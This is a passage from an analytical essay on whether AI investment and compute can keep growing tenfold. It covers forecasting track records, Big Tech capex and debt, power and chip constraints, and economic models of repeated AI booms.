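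Lohn and Musser priced OpenAI's trend line at what Google then charged for cloud computing. If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Even if the computing that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would have reached GDP only 11 months later.

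The forecast that the line would break within two or three years was right, and the line had already broken by then. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing projected by the line for its release date.

They wrongly expected further progress to depend much more on efficient methods and specialised uses than on massive increases in computing. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after their paper. Training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That was some 64 times as many as GPT-3 took, but roughly an eightieth of what OpenAI's trend line implied. Training compute had fallen far behind that trend but was still growing more than fourfold a year.

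Lohn and Musser also thought that coordinating many processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Engineers worked around it once the financial incentive was large enough. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 chips. A few years later, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 faster chips to train Grok 3.

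CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still described demand for the largest models as slowing. Growth had fallen from 11.5-fold a year to fivefold, but that was still fast enough to make "slowing" a misleading guide to the next few years.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that the institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

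Four of those answers were about well-known tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
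| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are large, but they aren't independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised all four results.

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Their errors look more like Morgan Stanley's 2009 forecast for mobile devices, which was too high when devices were counted narrowly, than like a consistent bias against new technology.

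Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it either. This is partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Still, the result is some evidence against expecting expert judgement to improve much on extrapolation.

The institute now surveys experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions in August and September. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which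 is on the list.

That does not refute the forecast, since 2026 is before 2040. But if an expert had assumed the same chance of success each year, the 60 percent would have implied only about a 7 percent chance by November 2026, so the median expert probably expected success years too late.

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question about AI's impact by 2040. Both experts and superforecasters gave higher estimates than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

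LEAP's results should be read with some care because the wording of a question can influence the answers. In the discussion under titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one critic objects that a baseline scenario in the survey already assumed faster progress than several other forecasts did. If so, panellists who chose it may have expected slower progress than it described.

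Forecasts made only a year ahead have been much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on tests of AI research tasks and difficult mathematics, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. But it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend.

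### Forecasts of spending in 2026

The companies that build AI data centres also underestimated their own spending, though by less. Fitzgerald compares the 2026 spending guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave during the year. Microsoft published no figure in January, so its first figure in the comparison is an outside estimate.

| Company | January 2026 | October 2026 | Change at midpoint |
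|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | Up to 21% |

Total guidance rose about 13 percent, from roughly $645 billion to $730 billion, and all four figures increased. The error is small compared with the growth in spending, which roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. Guidance is also partly a plan, so a company can raise it because it has decided to build more.

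Outside analysts' estimates were not always too low. The estimates for Microsoft that Wachter and Wachter used in June had a midpoint of $175 billion, slightly above the company's October figure. Microsoft cut its guidance because of late deliveries, which could explain the difference.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030 and concluded that it probably could. That growth would make possible a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. It left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so its forecast was only of what is feasible.

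Training compute matched the forecast almost exactly up to mid-2025. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which is the estimate for Grok 4.

Each model in OpenAI's GPT series had needed roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by improving a smaller model after its initial training, and it was under pressure to release quickly. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's flagship models could easily have concluded that scaling had ended, even though the company's spending on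 computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

There is less evidence about growth after 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest runs of 2026. Fourfold annual growth would have reached 1.8 × 10^27 by the middle of that year, so the guess is slightly below that trend, but the gap is well within its uncertainty. If the guess is right, growth of about threefold a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030.

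The 2024 study's forecast for data centres can be checked more directly. It was for single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI already lists an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana at about 1.1 gigawatts. The largest known site now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. A nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 21 million H100s, 14 times as many, at the chip speed and 40 percent utilisation used earlier.

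The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, a site could be large enough for such a run by early 2029. But the biggest planned site that Epoch AI highlights, Meta's Hyperion, is due to reach only 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If the record grew at the slower pace this implies, the run could not start until spring 2030 and would finish around the end of that year. Developers could avoid the delay by training across several sites.

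Epoch AI's forecast for Hyperion was too slow. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI expected the site in late 2029 or 2030 and argued that longer construction times would slow the growth of training compute. The current schedule is about two years earlier, although construction could still slip.

A more serious threat to the projection is that the leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that leading developers' computing power had grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continues and total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, those three companies would need all of it between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Either chip production has to speed up or their growth has to slow before 2030. The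 projection is on course so far, but it is most likely to fail in the years still to come.

### The present disagreement

Expert opinion still varies widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far more cautious than those of AI company heads, who warn that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is close.

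In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, moved his forecast closer to those of the company heads. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

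Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's earlier work with David Schneider-Joseph suggests one reason to expect delays. They calculated that, with existing technology, a three-month training run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations because chips spend too much of their time waiting for data, according to Epoch AI's summary of their paper, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

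The 2030 and 2040 dates refer to different events, so the forecasts are closer than the ten-year gap suggests. Full automation may require robots and changes in how businesses work, which could take years after AI matches the best experts. A 20 percent chance before 2029 is also large enough to take seriously.

Forecasters have often expected AI to slow down too soon, yet the steepest measured trends have also failed to last. Patel's argument may overestimate how long rapid growth will continue, because it relies heavily on rapid progress in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. An experiment's design is harder to grade, and METR found models much weaker at tasks that need judgement. Erdil's later date is more at risk of predicting a slowdown too soon. The limit on training runs is based on existing technology, and engineers have already overcome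 the limit on parallel processing that worried Lohn and Musser.

Past accuracy helps little in choosing between them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. The compute record is a somewhat better guide, since its longest and broadest trend produced the smallest error. But forecasters have no comparably long series that measures AI's progress towards automating all work.

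## Physical and financial limits on further tenfold growth

Extrapolating a trend works until the quantity gets close to a ceiling. The most obvious ceiling on AI investment and revenue is the size of the economy, which leaves room for only a few more tenfold increases.

### How many tenfold steps remain

The five largest companies' capital expenditure of about $755 billion in 2026 equals 13.7 percent of American private fixed investment, according to Wachter and Wachter. Private fixed investment is what businesses and households spend on long-lived assets such as homes, factories, machines and software, and it totals about $5.5 trillion a year. Ten times the companies' 2026 spending would be about $7.6 trillion, more than the total for all private fixed investment.

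That comparison divides worldwide spending by an American total. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects the mismatch. Goldman's economists subtract what the big companies were spending in 2022, add other AI companies in the United States and abroad, and use announced project locations to estimate where the money goes. They get about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The American part is 10.6 percent of the country's private fixed investment, so ten times as much would slightly exceed the total. The limit is tighter without housing, since Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts American nonresidential investment at $4.3 trillion a year.

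| Measure | Latest figure | Absolute ceiling | Tenfold steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the United States | $581 billion | $5.5 trillion (all private fixed investment) | 1.0 |
| AI investment worldwide | $1 trillion | $120 trillion (world economy) | 2.1 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $105 billion | $120 trillion (world economy) | 3.1 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 8 billion (world population) | 0.8 |

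These ceilings are far too high, because an economy that put all its investment into data centres would build no homes, hospitals or power lines. If AI took a third of American private fixed investment, AI investment would be about three times its 2026 level, which is only half a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. For ten times the 2026 level to fit within a third of private fixed investment, the total would have to more than triple, which would take about 24 years at 5 percent growth a year. So even if AI is ten times larger than the smartphone wave, investment in the next wave could hardly be ten times larger again until the economy had grown a great deal.

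Revenue has more room to grow because it starts lower. If it tripled every year, it would still reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye offer this calculation as a way to think about the growth rate, not as a forecast. That rate must either fall by then or transform the economy. Two tenfold steps would bring revenue to $10.5 trillion, about a fifth of the $50 trillion that Dwarkesh Patel estimates the world pays in wages. A third would bring it to about twice all wages, which is plausible only in a much larger economy. Dario Amodei told Patel that AI revenue would very probably reach trillions of dollars before 2030, which is between one and two tenfold steps above current revenue.

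Analysts of the big tech companies don't expect another tenfold increase in spending this decade. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030. Goldman Sachs strategists expect growth to slow from about 100 percent in 2026 to 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. But such estimates have been much too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). The flat forecast after 2027 may only mean that the companies haven't yet told analysts their plans.

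### Free cash flow, debt and share prices

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. In the third quarter of 2026, it was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, according to Finance.ua, which summarises a Financial Times report. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion.

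A single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet's shortfall, for example, included a European fine and the cost of chips it was preparing to sell. Over the past twelve months the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, though this was 70 percent less than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Free cash flow fell because spending rose, not because business weakened. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29 percent over twelve months while its free cash flow fell to −$42.4 billion.

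The gap between capex and operating cash flow is likely to widen. In a Reuters analysis reported by Khaleej Times, the five companies' yearly operating cash flow rises by $340 billion from 2025 to 2027 and their capex rises by $534 billion, or $1.57 for each new dollar of cash. Bank of America expects capex of $1.16 trillion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24 (2026). Oracle's capex is the highest relative to operating cash flow, at 174 percent in its last fiscal year.

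Bonds cover much of the shortfall. By early November the five companies had sold $370.7 billion of them in 2026, about a fifth of all bond borrowing by financially sound American companies, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Ten times that amount would be about twice the entire market's issuance over the same period. Borrowing can help pay for one more doubling or so, but it cannot grow tenfold unless the bond market becomes several times larger.

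Lenders have already become more selective. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports that investors ordered nearly five times the amount of these companies' bonds on sale in February, but less than twice the amount in July. The effect on price was small at that point, with the median extra yield over risk-free rates on bonds of more than 20 years rising from 1.09 to 1.18 percentage points. In October, however, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about 3.25 percent a year. The cost for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also reached records, at lower levels.

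Shareholders reacted more sharply. The market value of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet fell by almost $900 billion after their autumn results, and Alphabet's shares lost 13 percent. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, describes how Meta's shares fell 7 percent even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no immediate danger. But Phillips points out that the boom now depends on outside investors' willingness to fund it. A lower share price makes that funding more expensive, because the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

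The Goldman strategists in Al Bayan's report estimate that users must spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the big cloud companies to earn strong returns on their spending. That is almost ten times the August revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, or five to six times the $175–200 billion that You and Bye cite for all of generative AI. Investors in today's data centres are therefore already counting on most of another tenfold increase in revenue.

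### Electricity

Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 gigawatts of American AI data centres by 2032, which would require developers to add about 23 gigawatts a year. These data centres would use as much electricity as 156 million average homes, more homes than the country has.

The American grid has recently gained roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, mostly from solar panels and batteries. A solar farm produces about a quarter of its rated output on average and a battery only stores power, while an AI data centre runs day and night. The average output of each year's new plants is therefore probably well below 23 gigawatts, and homes, factories and electric cars need some of it too. To supply more power, existing plants can run for more hours, and developers can install their own gas turbines. But turbines are scarce enough that some people have bought them just to resell, according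 to Dylan Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation).

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. He estimates that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Amodei's rough figures from February rise from 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 to perhaps 300 in 2029. Yearly additions grow tenfold in just over two years in Amodei's forecast, but take three years to triple in Dylan Patel's. The slower forecast looks more realistic, because adding 300 gigawatts in one year would cost $12.3 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of the world economy.

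### Chips and memory

Factories need about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory to equip one gigawatt with a recent Nvidia design. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a manufacturer cuts chips.) Dwarkesh Patel quotes these figures from an earlier interview and warns that they may have changed. By these figures, memory takes up almost three-quarters of the silicon, and memory makers would have to supply about 12 million wafers for the 70 gigawatts of 2028, up from 5 million for this year's 30.

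The advanced processors depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost about $400 million each and use mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects output to reach around 100 machines a year by 2030.

Dwarkesh Patel finds it hard to believe that a shortage of mirrors can last. He estimates that $6 billion invested in chip factories can equip a new gigawatt every year, and that each gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year in AI revenue. With returns like that, somebody should pay Zeiss to expand. Dylan Patel agrees that this will happen eventually, but doubts it will in the next few years. Zeiss is several steps removed from the companies that sell AI, and only recently accepted that it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. Each supplier in between also has to believe in the demand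 before it builds. Dylan Patel's view seems right for the rest of the decade, so chip supply is more likely to delay a tenfold step than to prevent it.

### Construction time

A data centre takes one to two years to build, and parts of the supply chain take longer. Dylan Patel points out that a company planning to install more chips next year must therefore put up the buildings this year and order the turbines for the year after. He estimates that adding 100 gigawatts in a year would cost about $5 trillion for the computing equipment, or $7–10 trillion including buildings and power plants for the following years' growth. The faster the industry grows, the larger the share of its current spending that goes to future capacity.

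Delays are expensive because chips age quickly. If the equipment for one gigawatt costs $28 billion and lasts six years, and the power connection comes a year late, the owner loses about $4.7 billion of the equipment's value. The owner also owes interest on any debt during the delay.

### Why a company may not build for a trend it believes in

Amodei explained in his February interview with Dwarkesh Patel why Anthropic would not order enough computing power to keep up with its growth. The company began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year. If revenue rose tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centres take long to build, Anthropic would have to commit to the computing power for 2027 well before it knew whether that revenue would come. Amodei said that if the company committed to spending $1 trillion a year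 for five years, or $5 trillion in all, and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

If revenue instead grows fivefold a year, it goes from $10 billion to $50 billion to $250 billion, and the company is $750 billion short in the first year of the contract. The company also falls short if tenfold growth arrives late. After one year of tenfold growth and one year of no growth, revenue is $100 billion and the bill is $1 trillion.

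The example is extreme because it leaves no profit margin. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei gave less extreme round numbers, in which $100 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue and also covers research. At that ratio, a company that expects $1 trillion of revenue needs to buy $667 billion of computing power, and one that expects $250 billion needs $167 billion. The table shows the yearly profit or loss.

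| Computing power bought | Demand grows tenfold a year | Demand grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $667 billion | $333 billion profit | $417 billion loss |
| $167 billion | $83 billion profit | $83 billion profit |

The larger order has the higher expected profit only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two-thirds. A company that thinks the trend has a 60 percent chance of continuing would do better to plan for half the growth rate. A prudent company would want the chance to be well above two-thirds, because a loss of $417 billion would probably destroy it. If every company reasons this way, the industry builds too little for tenfold growth even though most of its leaders think such growth is likely.

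Competition pushes companies to buy more computing power. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of it was really much better than $300 billion, Dwarkesh Patel replied that it was, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Buying too little also turned out to be costly. Anthropic's revenue did grow nearly tenfold by the autumn, and it had to find more computing power at short notice. Dylan Patel says SpaceX could charge Anthropic and Google $25–40 million a year per megawatt for capacity it had already built, when the usual price was $10–15 million.

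Anthropic is now clearly taking more of the risk that Amodei described. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of spending on American data centres (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By September 2026 it planned to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure, according to the investment firm Invesco. The second figure covers many more contracts, so the two are not strictly comparable.

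### Efficiency, new kinds of finance and faster growth

Better chips can make up for a shortage of electricity. Dylan Patel says the latest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If the capacity added each year triples from 30 gigawatts to about 95 by 2029, and work per watt rises three- to fivefold again, the computing power added each year would rise roughly 10- to 16-fold. Software improvements help too. Meta told investors it expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Such gains make further tenfold growth in computing and use quite plausible, but they don't support the claim about money.

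New kinds of finance can spread the cost more widely. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion. It puts up about $8 billion, other investors and lenders provide the rest, and Meta pays rent from 2028 and 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh describes many variations, including loans secured on the chips. These arrangements let pension funds and insurers pay for assets that a technology company could not fund alone. They also make the debt harder to see, because a project can borrow heavily while its tenant's accounts look sound, and many projects rely on the same few tenants.

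S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the big companies are investing more relative to the wear on their existing assets than in any earlier cycle, including the dot-com boom, but that the financing does not yet have the features that made that boom fragile. In August, Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach 2.8 percent of American GDP in 2028, within the 2–5 percent range at which earlier build-outs of major technologies peaked. By November, it expected annualised AI spending to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4 percent of American GDP, according to *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The two forecasts may not measure quite the same thing, but the second is in the upper half of the historical range.

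Economists and investors disagree about whether borrowing on this scale will drive up interest rates. Dylan Patel's firm projects $11 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2029, about $5 trillion of it borrowed. He guesses that Meta, which recently borrowed at 5–6 percent, would be willing to pay 8 percent, and that banks, homebuyers and poorer governments would then have to pay more too. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save much of it, and that their savings gradually lower interest rates and help to fund the boom. Both effects may occur, one after the other. Companies have to borrow before the data centres exist, but the extra savings come only from income that the finished data centres produce, so higher interest rates are the more likely problem in the next few years.

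AI could also raise the financial limit by making the economy grow faster, an effect economists have modeled. Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario adds 58 percentage points to American growth by 2030. If private fixed investment grew in proportion, it would reach about $8.7 trillion, and ten times today's American AI investment would still take two-thirds of it.

Amodei, who expects more from AI than most economists do, thinks the economy might grow 10 to 20 percent a year. He accepts that computing power, now growing about threefold a year, cannot outgrow the economy forever. Once AI makes up a large share of output, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 10 to 20 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take 13 to 24 years, compared with about two at the present rate.

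### Deliberate slowing

Governments or AI companies could slow growth before it reaches any economic limit. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and outside review of Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei does not support a general pause.

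The waiting period would slow the growth of computing power only modestly. Training compute now rises tenfold in about 17 months. Adding one such wait to each tenfold step would lengthen that to 19 or 20 months, if nothing else changed. A government that blocked a training run outright could cause a much longer delay.

Invesco expected the September calls to have only a brief effect on investment. President Trump had dismissed the fears, commentators in China had described them as scaremongering, and Anthropic had not changed its spending plans. Invesco also argued that cheaper versions of existing models would keep attracting new users even if the best models stopped improving. That is plausible for a year or two, but cheaper models would be a weaker source of growth than better ones, since much of the revenue growth in early 2026 followed a jump in the models' abilities.

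Local restrictions on building data centres may matter sooner. Dylan Patel mentions a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. Such rules reduce the supply of computing power and raise its price. Some investors feared more restrictions after the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections, though Goldman Sachs considered the risk to AI investment limited.

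Restrictions on releasing models reduce revenue, but companies must still pay for computing power. Dylan Patel thinks such restrictions have already begun, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have held back their strongest models. A long delay would put the whole industry in the position Amodei's example describes. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and it would probably owe most of that money even if the revenue came years late.

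## Economic models of repeated booms

The size of the economy limits spending on AI, so the tenfold claim can hold for several more waves only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Economists have modeled how that might happen, and whether one AI boom makes another more likely. Their predictions range from a gain of about one percent of GDP to a world economy that doubles every few weeks.

### A boom size inferred from spending

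Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, built the model that bears most directly on successive waves. They start from the fact that the big technology companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow in line with their spending. If the companies judge their prospects correctly, their spending shows how much more productive AI has become.

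The model splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its productivity, *z*, and its capital, *K*, meaning its buildings and equipment:

output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Productivity in the AI sector normally stays constant, but on rare occasions it jumps by a fixed factor. Wachter and Wachter call such a jump a boom, and they infer its size in four steps:

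1. Firms add capital until another dollar of it earns just enough to cover its yearly cost. For AI that cost is 40 cents, made up of a 15-cent return for investors and 25 cents for wear and obsolescence.
2. Under this rule, the capital that firms want is proportional to productivity. If productivity triples, they want three times as much capital.
3. The five largest companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of it.
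4. Their investment from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to $2,452 billion. A 2.69-fold jump in productivity accounts for this total. About $1,050 billion of it expands the capital, and about $1,400 billion replaces equipment as it wears out.

The companies' yearly investment grows sevenfold from 2022 to 2027, but the implied jump is much smaller because so much of the money pays for replacement. By the same formula, a tenfold jump would have justified about $10.4 trillion of investment over the four years, more than four times the actual figure.

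Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to express maximum uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, and did not estimate it from data. These assumptions give three scenarios, which they call moderate, transformative and singularity.

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
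|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (moderate) | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One (transformative) | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two (singularity) | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The extra GDP comes on top of the roughly 19 percent the economy would grow anyway over seven years. AI made up about 3 percent of output before the boom.

In the moderate scenario, yearly investment ends up 60 percent below the 2027 estimate even if the first boom is real, because companies then have the capital they want and only need to replace it. Keeping investment near its 2027 level takes a second boom.

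In the model, each boom multiplies the AI sector's output by about 2.7, so each adds 2.7 times as much output as the one before. The first raises yearly output from $870 billion to $2.3 trillion, a gain of about $1.5 trillion, and a second would add about $4 trillion. Measured by added output, the model's wave ratio is 2.7, close to the threefold steps that Fundrise found in market value. This agreement doesn't independently support a rule, because Wachter and Wachter assume that each later boom multiplies output by as much as the first. Two booms multiply output by 7.2 and three by 19.5, so tenfold growth takes between two and three booms.

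Wachter and Wachter derive the yearly chance of a boom after 2030 from share prices. In May 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 index paid yearly dividends of about 1.06 percent of their share price. If investors require a return of 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A boom raises AI productivity by 169 percent, so a 4 percent chance of one each year produces average growth of about 7 percent. At that rate, the average wait for a boom is 25 years, and the chance of no boom in 20 years is 44 percent.

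This 4 percent is the weakest number in the model. It is calculated as if all expected dividend growth across the stock market came from AI, and it omits share buybacks, which also return cash to investors. If buybacks bring the total payout to 2.5 percent, and ordinary economic growth supplies two percentage points of the remaining 5.5 percent, the yearly chance of a boom falls to about 2 percent and the average wait doubles to almost 50 years.

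### Whether the spending rests on sound expectations

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment reflects what managers believe, and that managers can be wrong. An economist applying the same method to telecommunications carriers in the late 1990s would have inferred a large jump in productivity from investment that was based partly on a false belief about traffic.

Competition can also lead companies to overinvest even when they hold no false beliefs. In the Bank for International Settlements' model of the AI investment race, they overinvest by about 50 percent. If that excess applies to the whole four-year total, the implied productivity jump falls from 2.7 to 1.9.

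Wachter and Wachter reply by repeating their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so it stays large for all five companies. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to win its rivals' customers has a reason to build more even if the technology has not improved. Oracle's high figure probably reflects the small size of its data-centre business in 2022 more than it reflects AI.

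Companies may also be building for the AI they expect rather than the AI they have. The model rules this out by assuming that nobody foresees the period of likely booms until 2028. If companies had always seen a 50 percent chance of a boom in the following year, the model's formula would put the jump that has already happened at about 1.9.

The estimate also depends on other inputs. Almost half of the $2,452 billion is a forecast for 2027, and if spending that year only matched 2026, the jump would be about 2.4. If AI capital wears out more slowly, at 15 percent a year instead of 25, the jump would be 2.2. The estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers may invest too little and the total leaves out companies such as xAI. None of these changes brings the figure close to ten.

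Revenue is a more direct test. In the model, AI-sector output grows by about $1.5 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which is seven or eight times what You and Bye's figures suggest all of generative AI was earning in August 2026. The comparison is rough, because AI also earns money indirectly, for example by improving the advertising that Meta and Google sell. Still, with about a year left, customers are not yet paying for a jump as large as the spending implies.

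### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who described boom-and-bust cycles over the past century, has also looked for repeated accelerations over a far longer period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The early estimates are based on population, because most people then lived close to subsistence. He found three growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at a roughly constant pace.

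| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years (fitted) | 144-fold | More than 9.2 |

The fitted doubling time for industry is much shorter than the 15 years or so that Hanson observed at the time. In his preferred formula, one mode can replace another sharply or gradually, and the industrial transition is so gradual that industry overtakes the older mode only around 2020. With the observed 15-year doubling time, industry grows about 60 times as fast as farming.

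If the next transition brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated a doubling time of a week to a month, based on speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold from a doubling time of 15 years, but those figures give three weeks to three months. He argued that only something that replaces human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

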